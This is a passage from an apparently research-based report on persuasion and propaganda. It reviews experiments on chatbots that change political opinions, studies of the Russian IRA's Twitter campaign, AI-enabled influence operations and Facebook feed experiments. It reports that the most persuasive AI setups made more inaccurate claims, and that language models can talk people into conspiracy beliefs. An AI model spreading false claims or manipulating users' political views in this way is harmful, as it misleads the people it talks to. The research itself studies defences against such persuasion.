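If she checked just the question she had got wrong, her trust in the accurate source would rise to 93%, and she would know that the flatterer wasn't always right. Outcome-based updating needs only a few such checks to separate the two sources, whereas belief-based updating can favour the flatterer indefinitely. A propagandist therefore has good reason to choose subjects on which checks are rare or slow, such as a foreign war or the effects of a tax policy. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect ordinary news outlets to slant their coverage most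 on these subjects too.

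## Persuasive AI in conversation with people who disagree

Most experiments on persuasive AI test systems that argue for an assigned position from the first message, rather than flatterers that spend time agreeing with people first. In the largest experiments, people who disagreed with the AI changed their views more than people who already agreed. If people's own resistance to unwelcome messages protected them from this approach, those who disagreed should have changed their views least.

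### The main experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Their final agreement was on average 9.4 points higher than a control group's.

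In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for election candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two. They knew it would try to persuade them. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

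In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to argue with Americans about immigration or political topics in schools. Some participants read a single message and others had a six-turn conversation. GPT-4 argued against the participant's existing view, unless the participant was neutral or in the control group, which heard about board games.

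The newest experiments compare AI with skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired participants with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Experiment | Participants | Subject | Average shift towards the AI's side | How much remained |
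|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 (UK) | 707 political issues | 9.4 points | 36–42% after a month (GPT-4o only) |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 2,306 (US), 1,530 (Canada), 2,118 (Poland) | Election candidates | Among opponents, 1.5–3.9 points in the US and about 10 elsewhere | About a third after a month |
| Argyle and colleagues, 2025 | 3,681 (US) | Immigration, schools | 2.5–4 points | No follow-up |
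| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 (UK) | 10 policies | About 14 points | 14% after 5–10 months |

In the 2026 experiments, AI systems in text conversations about policy moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), Lisa Argyle had concluded from that year's studies that AI was a very good persuader but probably not a superhuman one.

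### Opponents have further to move

In the 2025 UK experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved 15.2 points towards it, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move the average participant 15.9 points and those who disagreed 26.5.

This doesn't mean that disagreement makes people easier to persuade. Someone whose agreement is at 90 can rise by only 10 points, while someone at 10 can rise by 90, a limit researchers call a ceiling effect. Two imaginary audiences hearing the same argument illustrate how this affects the averages. In the first, everyone moves 20% of the way towards full agreement. In the second, which has a recipient-conflict penalty, people move 40% of the way if they are very close to full agreement, and this share falls steadily to zero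 as their distance from it approaches 100 points.

| Starting agreement | Room to move | Shift without a penalty for distance | Shift with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 70 | 14 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 30 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Average for everyone | | 10 | 6.8 |
| Average for those below 50 | | 16 | 6 |

People who disagree move 1.6 times as far as the average person without the penalty, and slightly less than average with it. The ratio in the real experiments was about 1.6, which matches the result without the penalty. The match is partly luck, because the starting positions in the table are invented and real participants weren't spread so evenly. Still, a steep penalty for distance would be hard to reconcile with these results. On ordinary policy questions, opponents seem to have closed roughly the same share of the gap as everyone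 else.

The 2026 experiments are consistent with this. Among people who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the type of persuader. These figures count any change of side, so some of these people may have moved only from 45 to 55. AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who started with low agreement (8.7 points at the 25th percentile) than among those who started with high agreement (3.7 points at the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues note that the second group had less room to change, which may explain part of the difference.

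These results contrast with the cognitive cascade model, whose agents either adopt a message's position completely or ignore it. Real people can move partway toward a position, so a persuader can influence a firm opponent without starting from a moderate position.

### Where people did resist

People resisted much more strongly when the subject was an American presidential candidate. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), Cornell University's account of the research, the chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports shifts of 10 points or more when the same team tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic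 drugs.

American voters moved little even though people who oppose a candidate have plenty of room to become more favourable, so a ceiling effect can't explain the result. Argyle suggests that attitudes towards national candidates resist change because they matter to people and come with clear cues from political parties, and that the United States is highly polarised. If so, resistance depends more on how strongly people hold a belief than on how far it is from the message. The comparison between countries isn't a clean test, because the candidates and arguments also differed.

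The ceiling helps explain the results among supporters. Nature Asia reports that chatbots slightly strengthened people's support for a candidate they already preferred, whereas Argyle says the AI persuaded only people who initially opposed the candidate. A small gain among people already near the top of the scale could look like no effect.

In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, everyone except the neutral participants heard an argument against their own view. The resulting shifts of 2.5 to 4 points show that people don't simply reject such arguments, even on subjects the researchers chose for being divisive. GPT-4 moved liberals towards the conservative position more easily on schools than on immigration. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had better arguments about schools or liberals held firmer views on immigration.

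They also found that moving closer to opponents on an issue usually didn't make participants respect them more. After reading a single message about immigration, for example, people became more moderate but no more willing to see the other side as reasonable. A change in belief distance therefore doesn't necessarily change trust, although many of the simulations link the two.

A platform might estimate someone's position on an issue from their posts, but the posts may not show how strongly they hold it. A person at 80 who has never thought much about the issue can look the same as one at 80 who has campaigned on it for years. A filter based on distance would give both the same protection, even though the campaigner needs it much less.

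### How beliefs move during a conversation

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that half moved 20 and the rest didn't move. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, using PersuasionTrace, a system that asks participants for their current belief after every message from the AI. GPT-5 took the side opposite to the participant's, for example on whether social media makes people stupid.

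The researchers used a statistical method to sort people into two groups by how their beliefs moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group, of 44 people, moved an average of 0.04 towards the AI's side, and the second, of 40, moved an average of 0.44. The second group moved mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back before settling. The first few messages may therefore matter most, and a measurement taken halfway through a conversation could overstate the final effect.

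The split into two groups is provisional. The sample was small, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differ mainly in how much people moved overall. Sorting people by how much they moved will tend to group those who moved little, even if resistance varies smoothly across the population. Answering the same question after every message may also have encouraged people to keep their answers steady.

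The experiment also adds to doubts about using language models as stand-ins for human audiences. When ordinary language models played the person being persuaded, merely repeating that the proposition was true or false moved them more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition moved a simulated person's belief in government censorship of the internet from 0.03 to 0.92, while arguments left it almost unchanged.

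Moore and colleagues made the simulated person behave more realistically by giving it an explicit set of linked beliefs and a rule for updating them. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention spans would support the belief that social media makes people stupid. This version changed its beliefs less in response to repetition than to arguments. A simulated audience apparently needs prior beliefs that persist from one message to the next, or it will make propaganda look more effective than it is.

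### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive AI systems presented many factual claims. In the 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models to different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or providing information. The information strategy worked best, moving opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

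Training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This added 2.3 points for open-source models. It raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a much larger version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist wouldn't need one of the biggest systems. Model size had a smaller effect, with a tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.6 points.

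Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. On average, the models made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations made 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about 0.9.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This suggests that developers could make AI more truthful without making it less convincing. However, it also means that listeners were not noticeably harder to persuade when claims were false. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

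One likely reason is that most supporting claims don't contradict anything the listener already believes. The woman who thinks burglary is rising has an opinion about burglary but probably none about the number of insurance claims for stolen televisions. If a chatbot told her that these claims had halved, the figure might be new to her but not seem implausible. Like Barbara's remark about New York, most such claims, true or invented, would get through a filter that compared them with her beliefs.

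The number of claims also helps explain AI's lead over human experts. AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI and studied its replies to their own past conversations.

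A platform could impose a similar limit on automated accounts without estimating anyone's beliefs or deciding which claims are true. But the slower AI was still about as persuasive as an expert human, so the limit would remove only part of the effect. A campaign might also avoid the limit by spreading its claims over several conversations, which the experiment didn't test.

### Does it help to know the listener?

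The experiments suggest that knowing what someone believes adds little to an AI's persuasiveness in a single conversation, although the liars in the reputation game used such knowledge to get past resistance. In the 2025 UK experiments, some models received the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and others had also been trained on personal details such as age and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points across all the methods, and no method added more than 1 point.

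Other studies found no gain, which is consistent with such a small effect. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more between message types, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43. They report that Lin and colleagues also detected no benefit.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports more favourable results. In one of its experiments, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to give politicians who used those messages about $2 more out of $100 for each standard deviation of difference in how liberal the participants were. But this experiment compared messages that matched a person's politics with ones that suited the opposite side. A mismatched message may be worse than a general one, so the comparison can overstate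 the value of personalisation. The persuasiveness ratings also do not measure whether people changed their minds.

Giving a chatbot personal details at the start may also have had only a small effect in conversations because it can learn about someone as they talk. A model that could ask questions and respond to objections may not have needed the details in advance. This would also help to explain why conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message in the UK experiments, by 41% for one version of GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, however, so the value of conversation probably depends on the model and how it argues.

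Flattery didn't add much in a single conversation either. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model was sycophantic towards almost everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but wasn't associated with changes in their opinions. Since there were few conversations without flattery to compare, the experiment could have missed an effect. It also didn't test the strategy of agreeing with someone for weeks to gain their trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes recent research suggesting that people find AI content more persuasive after longer and more personal interactions, so personalisation could matter more in an ongoing relationship than in a ten-minute experiment.

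### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Contradicting people's beliefs can also help them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the fall in belief at 16.5 percentage points among 2,190 participants, after three turns of conversation.

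In one conversation, a participant argued that burning jet fuel couldn't have melted the steel in the World Trade Center. GPT-4 agreed that the fuel burns at too low a temperature to melt steel, but explained that the participant's conclusion didn't follow, because steel loses about half its strength at 650°C, well below its melting point.

A recipient-conflict penalty would have made this conversation less likely, especially for the participants most certain of the theory. As with the burglary posts, the penalty would have worked against the people whose beliefs were wrong.

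Later research suggests that the arguments themselves produced the change. Waldron describes a follow-up by Rand, Pennycook and colleagues in which AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so special trust in AI can't be the whole explanation. But in 2026, Costello and colleagues reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

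A falsehood penalty would treat the two uses differently if someone could check the claims. Listeners don't seem able to check them reliably during the conversation, so Hackenburg and colleagues argue that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the AI than on its audience.

### Would people listen if nobody paid them?

The main objection to all these experiments is that researchers paid people to read messages they might otherwise have ignored. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The experiments largely guarantee that people receive the message and measure whether they accept it.

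The average effect on opponents could be much smaller if few of them agree to talk to a chatbot. Suppose that one in 50 people who oppose a policy agreed to discuss it with a campaign's chatbot and moved 15.2 points, as opponents did in the UK experiments. The average shift among all opponents would be only 0.3 points. The volunteers might also be unusually open to persuasion, in which case 15.2 points would overestimate the effect on everyone else.

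In the 2025 UK experiments, participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but they continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Many were apparently interested enough to carry on once they had started talking to the AI. In a test with real money in the 2026 experiments, people who talked to an AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than those who talked to professional fundraisers. The effect on a new donation had disappeared about four and a half months later.

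AI's effect on opinions faded in the 2026 policy experiments, which is another reason for caution. It fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered the follow-up survey, typically ten months later. One conversation might influence a vote the following week, but a campaign seeking lasting change would probably have to reach people repeatedly.

If people do avoid these conversations in everyday life, avoidance is their main protection. The experiments suggest that once people are listening, disagreement protects them much less on ordinary policy questions. A defence that relies on avoidance therefore works only as well as people can recognise persuasive conversations and stay out of them. This may become harder, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and someone who asks a chatbot a question has already given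 it their attention.

Warnings could help people who don't avoid the conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers randomly assigned some participants to see a general warning before a language model tried to change their minds. In one study, they also told a third group about the model's specific motives. The warning helped protect people, and unlike a recipient-conflict penalty, it doesn't require anyone to know the recipient's beliefs. A warning probably won't be enough by itself, since the American voters in Lin and colleagues' study knew the chatbot would try to persuade them and their views still shifted.

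## Russian propaganda on Twitter and the audience it reached

Many of the experiments on persuasive AI tested arguments that contradicted participants' beliefs. But propagandists can choose their audience, and people who already agree with them may be the easiest to reach. A recipient-conflict penalty acts only on messages that contradict their recipients' beliefs, so its value depends partly on how much propaganda does this. The Russian campaign around the 2016 US presidential election provides some evidence, because two research teams linked its Twitter posts to surveys of Twitter users.

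The Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, report that it produced more than 57,000 Twitter posts in 2016, along with about 5,000 on Facebook and Instagram. According to Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, researchers and US investigators broadly agree that the IRA wanted to deepen political divisions and help Donald Trump. It sought to help him either by winning voters over or by encouraging disaffected liberals to abstain or vote for a third party. Only winning over Hillary Clinton's supporters would have required the IRA to contradict its audience.

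### Who received the posts

Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. They also collected 1.2 billion posts from the last eight months of the campaign, covering every account these people followed, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as foreign propaganda. About 63% of the users had at least one Russian post in their timelines, which would correspond to 32 million Americans.

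Most users received very few. The table gives approximate numbers of posts per person, calculated from the published totals.

| Users, ranked by exposure | Number of people | Share of all Russian posts received | Posts per person over eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 15 | 70% | 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 135 | 28% | 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% | 1,346 | 2% | 10 |

The Russian posts appeared in people's timelines, but nobody knows how many of them people read. The 15 people with the most Russian posts in their timelines would have had to read about 140 a day to get through them all.

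Users who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. A filter that blocked every Russian post sent to 100 Democrats but allowed every one sent to 100 strong Republicans would have removed only about a tenth of the Russian posts the two groups received. Removing the busiest accounts would have worked much better, because 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in people's timelines.

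By election day, 75–80% of the exposure came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow. The posts therefore often seemed to be recommended by someone the recipient knew or liked.

Bail and colleagues studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week in late 2017. They looked at who interacted with IRA accounts, for example by liking or retweeting their posts. The best predictor was how many of the political accounts a person followed were on their own side, then interest in politics, then frequency of Twitter use. Republicans weren't significantly more likely than Democrats to interact with the accounts, but only 76 people in this analysis had done so, and people who received the posts may not have interacted with them. Both studies suggest that the audience was largely committed partisans.

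Neither team compared the posts' content with each recipient's beliefs, so it is an inference that the two matched. The IRA also impersonated people on the left, and a strong Republican might have received one of those posts from a friend who was mocking it.

### Did the posts change minds?

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between receiving Russian posts and changes in opinion. They asked about eight issues, including a border wall with Mexico, and about how far apart people thought the candidates were. The average relationships were about 0.05 standard deviations, and they could rule out anything larger than 0.2 for all but one of 18 outcomes.

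The results for voting were similar. The best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is about the size of Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin (0.77 points), so the survey doesn't quite rule out an effect that would matter in a close state, though it makes a large effect unlikely. Nobody randomly assigned the posts, so these figures don't establish cause and effect either.

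This could count as a success for the recipient-conflict penalty. Twitter users tend to follow people they agree with, which limits their exposure to conflicting views much as the penalty would. If this kept Russian posts away from undecided voters and Clinton's supporters, it may partly explain why so few people changed their minds. Eady and colleagues say that the relationship between exposure and attitude change could have been different if the posts had reached other people. But the IRA may have targeted Republicans deliberately, in which case the posts reached their intended audience.

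### What the penalty lets through

The woman already thinks burglary is rising, so the campaign's invented claim that burglaries doubled is only one point away from her own view. Even if she stayed at 7 on the scale, the post could persuade her to vote in a local election she would otherwise have skipped. It could also make her more certain of her view, angrier at people who disagree, or more likely to repeat the false figure.

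Becoming more certain would also make her harder to correct. When she was 80% sure of her view, one contrary report from an unfamiliar news site cut her trust in the site from 50% to 29% and her confidence in her view to 57%. If propaganda that matched her view had first made her 95% sure, the same report would have cut her trust in the site to 9% and her confidence only to 86%.

Some propaganda uses beliefs its recipients already hold to discourage them from acting. Bail and colleagues cite research suggesting that the IRA tried to discourage African Americans from voting by spreading negative messages about Clinton. Someone who preferred Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the Democratic nomination, might already have thought badly of her. A post saying that she didn't deserve his vote would match his opinion but be intended to change what he did on election day. A filter that compared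 only what the post said about Clinton with his opinion of her would let it through.

To reduce this kind of propaganda, a platform would have to penalise some content for matching its readers' beliefs. Researchers have tried cutting like-minded content from people's Facebook feeds, which is closer to this approach than penalising content that conflicts with recipients' beliefs.

### Believing false news that fits one's politics

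People are more willing to believe false news when it suits their side. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of true and false news. In 31 of the samples, participants rated both news that favoured their own side and news that favoured the other. They rated a typical headline about 0.4 standard deviations less accurate when it favoured the other side. The paper reports this effect as 0.78 standard deviations because its measure adds together the effects on true and false news.

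People's scepticism towards news that conflicts with their beliefs didn't make them significantly better at telling true news from false. The experiments in effect measured the penalty that people already apply to such news, which lowered belief in accurate and inaccurate reports by similar amounts.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, reached the same conclusion from 256,337 judgements in 31 American experiments. They separately estimated how well people told true headlines from false ones and how readily people called headlines true in general. People were readier to call a headline true when it agreed with their politics (an effect of 0.29 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.37), but agreement had no clear effect on their ability to tell true from false (0.10, from −0.01 to 0.20). As a result, people more often accepted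 false headlines that suited their side.

People who scored well on a reasoning test were better at spotting false news overall, but political agreement had a larger effect on their readiness to believe news than on other people's. Sultan and colleagues advise caution about this result because the difference was modest and earlier studies conflict.

Researchers disagree about whether the problem is too much belief in agreeable news or too little in unwelcome news. Pfänder and Altay favour the second explanation, because people's judgements of agreeable news weren't significantly tilted towards belief. However, professional fact-checkers had already identified most of the false headlines in these experiments. Participants in three American studies that used newly published headlines were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. New propaganda is probably more like those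 headlines.

Agreement may also matter partly because agreeable news is more familiar. In the six experiments that measured familiarity, Sultan and colleagues found that it had a much stronger association with belief (1.03). A propagandist can make a claim familiar by repeating it.

People may help spread a false claim without believing it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that extreme partisans may share clearly false information to support their own side or destabilise their opponents.

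### Automated campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Propagandists now use AI to invent people who appear to hold the views the propagandists want to promote. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes a Russian operation with a fake research platform and an Iranian one that planted articles and posted comments in bulk. The Russian material included anti-Ukraine propaganda, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A fake expert or journalist could impress both supporters and opponents, so the disguise doesn't reveal the intended audience.

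Anthropic found nine influence operations that used its AI model Claude, WDBO reports. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary people and spent a week amplifying the same political view. Making a view look popular could encourage people who already hold it and sway those who are undecided.

Other campaigns have a clearer intended audience. *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, is about Iranian narratives on the social network Bluesky that appeal to Americans' existing dislike of long wars. A penalty on content that conflicts with recipients' beliefs would do little to stop such messages from reaching people who share that dislike.

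Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, uses people's existing beliefs to turn them against a party. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) reports that in October 2026 more than 50 fake personas posted about the American, Israeli and French elections. In 2024, the network posed as conservative voters who opposed aid to Ukraine. It now tells Americans that Democrats have abandoned Israel, which may use a voter's support for Israel to weaken their support for the Democrats. For a pro-Israel Democrat, this message agrees with one belief and conflicts with another, so the size of the penalty would depend on which belief the filter measured.

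More than 1,000 other accounts spread Doppelgänger's posts in busy conversations under tweets by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. This exposed the posts to readers of many political views, but Alethea found little authentic engagement with them.

Other campaigns recruit real supporters to do the posting. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill, and AI turns it into thousands of different messages, each adapted to a volunteer's background and writing style. The volunteers then post them on their own accounts. The paper cites investigative reporting that LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes comments for users to post, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

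These campaigns try to get supporters to post, so that the message then reaches their friends and followers. Many of those people probably agree already, and the others receive the message from someone they know, which may make them less likely to dismiss it. An insincerity penalty would have little effect, because supporters can sincerely believe a message they didn't write. Kunst and colleagues describe how the system works but don't measure whether it persuades anyone.

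Varying the wording may help a campaign escape detection more than it helps convince readers. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw false claims repeated in either AI-varied or identical wording. Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief compared with a control group, although the results hinted at an effect for the exact claims that AI had reworded.

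Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents write the posts and replies, although people set up the agents and give them instructions. For *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) used a language model to classify 673,127 posts. They counted a post as propaganda if it used persuasive techniques to promote an agenda. Political propaganda made up about 1% of all posts but 42% of political posts. As with the IRA, a few accounts wrote much of the propaganda, with ten of nearly 94,000 agents producing 24% of the political propaganda.

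Jose and colleagues didn't classify the posts by whether they addressed supporters or opponents. Five communities contained 70% of the political propaganda, mainly because one of them was the site's huge general forum. Political propaganda made up a much larger share of the posts in some small political communities, reaching 68% in one called "gotv", a common abbreviation for "get out the vote". The name suggests an effort to mobilise supporters, but there is little sign in the agents' replies that it worked on the site as a whole. Under political propaganda posts, 69% of comments were neither political nor propaganda, and only 6.6% were political propaganda.

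### Mobilisation and hostility

Propaganda that mostly reaches supporters may achieve very little. Bail and colleagues point out that political messages often have minimal effects because the people most likely to see them already have firm views. The IRA also had a lot of competition. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, users in Eady and colleagues' study received an average of 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. American sources probably contributed much more to any hardening of partisan views. AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but DiResta (2026) says in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that their influence on public opinion is still an open question.

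The evidence on mobilisation is limited. One of the voting measures used by Eady and colleagues would have registered Clinton supporters who stayed at home and Trump supporters who voted instead of staying at home. It showed no gain for Trump, but it combined these effects with changes of candidate and relied on self-reported turnout. It also didn't cover donations, volunteering or protests. Bail and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that IRA accounts got American activists to attend rallies, an effect that a survey of ordinary voters would probably miss.

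*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (2022) describes a working paper in which Twitter users contacted by IRA bots changed how often they tweeted and the tone of their tweets. That evidence is correlational, and tweeting more is a weak sign that someone will vote.

Bail and colleagues measured hostility by asking people how warmly they felt towards the other party and whether they would mind a member of it marrying into their family. They found no significant change after people interacted with IRA accounts, but only 44 people did so for the first time during the month between the surveys. A simple comparison with a group that small would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Eady and colleagues cite field experiments in which targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01. A large rise in hostility is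 therefore unlikely, but Bail and colleagues' study could easily have missed a modest one. Many of the people who interacted with the accounts may also have already been too hostile to become much more hostile.

Propaganda could also increase hostility among bystanders. Bail and colleagues suggest that someone who watches a trusted contact argue with a fake member of the other party may come to think worse of that party. AI could make such arguments common. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small language models play political characters and reply to Reddit posts. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, their replies followed the assigned ideology more closely and were more extreme. One of the four models also judged all the replies, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react.

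A recipient-conflict penalty might reduce this kind of hostility, because a fake opponent's post takes a position far from the reader's own. But if the filter compared the post with her opinion of the other party instead, it would detect no conflict, because an obnoxious fake opponent matches what she already expects.

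## Feed experiments on Facebook and X

A platform that adopted a recipient-conflict penalty would make its feeds match readers' beliefs more closely. No platform appears to have published a test of this as a defence against propaganda. The nearest experiments made feeds match readers' beliefs less closely, or moved hostile posts up or down.

### Cutting like-minded content on Facebook

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that did the reverse of a recipient-conflict penalty. During the 2020 US election, the researchers worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to change the feeds of about half of 23,377 consenting users for three months. The ranking software moved down everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, whatever the posts were about. A conservative user therefore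 saw fewer of a conservative friend's holiday photos as well as fewer of that friend's political posts.

The table shows the share of each group's feed that came from each type of source, with the approximate number of posts per day in brackets.

| Source of posts | Normal feed | Feed with less like-minded content |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% (143) | 36.2% (92) |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% (55) | 27.9% (71) |
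| Neither | 25.6% (68) | 35.9% (92) |

The researchers then compared the two groups on eight measures, including hostility towards the other party, how extreme people's views were, and belief in claims that suited their own side. They found no measurable effect on any of them and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

One likely reason is that Facebook users see few political posts. For the typical American user, about 7% of posts were political, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. Someone who saw 267 posts a day would see about 18 political ones, 10 of them from like-minded sources, and cutting those 10 by a third would remove only three or four. Participants also compensated a little by liking, sharing or commenting on the like-minded posts they still saw at a higher rate, and they were less likely to engage with cross-cutting ones.

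Removing a third of like-minded content didn't make people less polarised, but Nyhan and colleagues warn that adding more could still polarise them. They chose to reduce it partly for ethical reasons, which may also explain why nobody has published the opposite experiment. If adding more has no effect either, a recipient-conflict penalty would be harmless but useless. A penalty also wouldn't have much to remove, since the typical user got only 14.7% of their posts from cross-cutting sources.

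The change bears directly on propaganda because it reduced posts from sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly sharing misinformation by more than a quarter, from 0.76% of what people saw to 0.55%. This suggests that most of those posts had been reaching people through like-minded sources. A recipient-conflict penalty would have left them in place, and might have shown people more of them to replace the posts it demoted.

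### Offering people the other side's views

Two other teams encouraged people to follow sources they disagreed with. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets. News from outlets on the other political side made people less hostile towards the opposing party, by about 0.03 standard deviations according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Levy found no evidence that the outlets' leanings changed people's political opinions.

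Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets with opposing views, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. Facebook was in effect already applying a mild recipient-conflict penalty, probably because its algorithm promotes whatever people are likely to click on. Levy concludes that such algorithms may increase polarisation by limiting exposure to opposing news.

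*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) studied 697 Democrats and 542 Republicans on Twitter. The researchers offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account that retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. After a month, the Republicans who received the offer had become more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Among those who had read the messages closely enough to answer every question about them, the estimated effect was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from no effect.

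Levy's experiment showed people content from news outlets, whereas many of the accounts in the Twitter experiment belonged to politicians and prominent commentators, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues couldn't identify what caused the backfire. Republicans may have reacted against these politicians and commentators, or against seeing more politics.

On average, neither experiment persuaded people to adopt the other side's opinions, so a recipient-conflict penalty would have prevented few conversions. It could still have helped against a campaign meant to deepen divisions, like the Russian one of 2016, because posts that harden opponents' views help such a campaign succeed. If the backfire among Republicans is real, hiding such posts from people who disagree with them would do some good. But Levy's results suggest that the penalty would also hide news that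 makes people slightly less hostile.

These results may not apply to chatbots, which, unlike retweeted slogans, can answer objections. Chatbots did change opponents' views in the UK experiments.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

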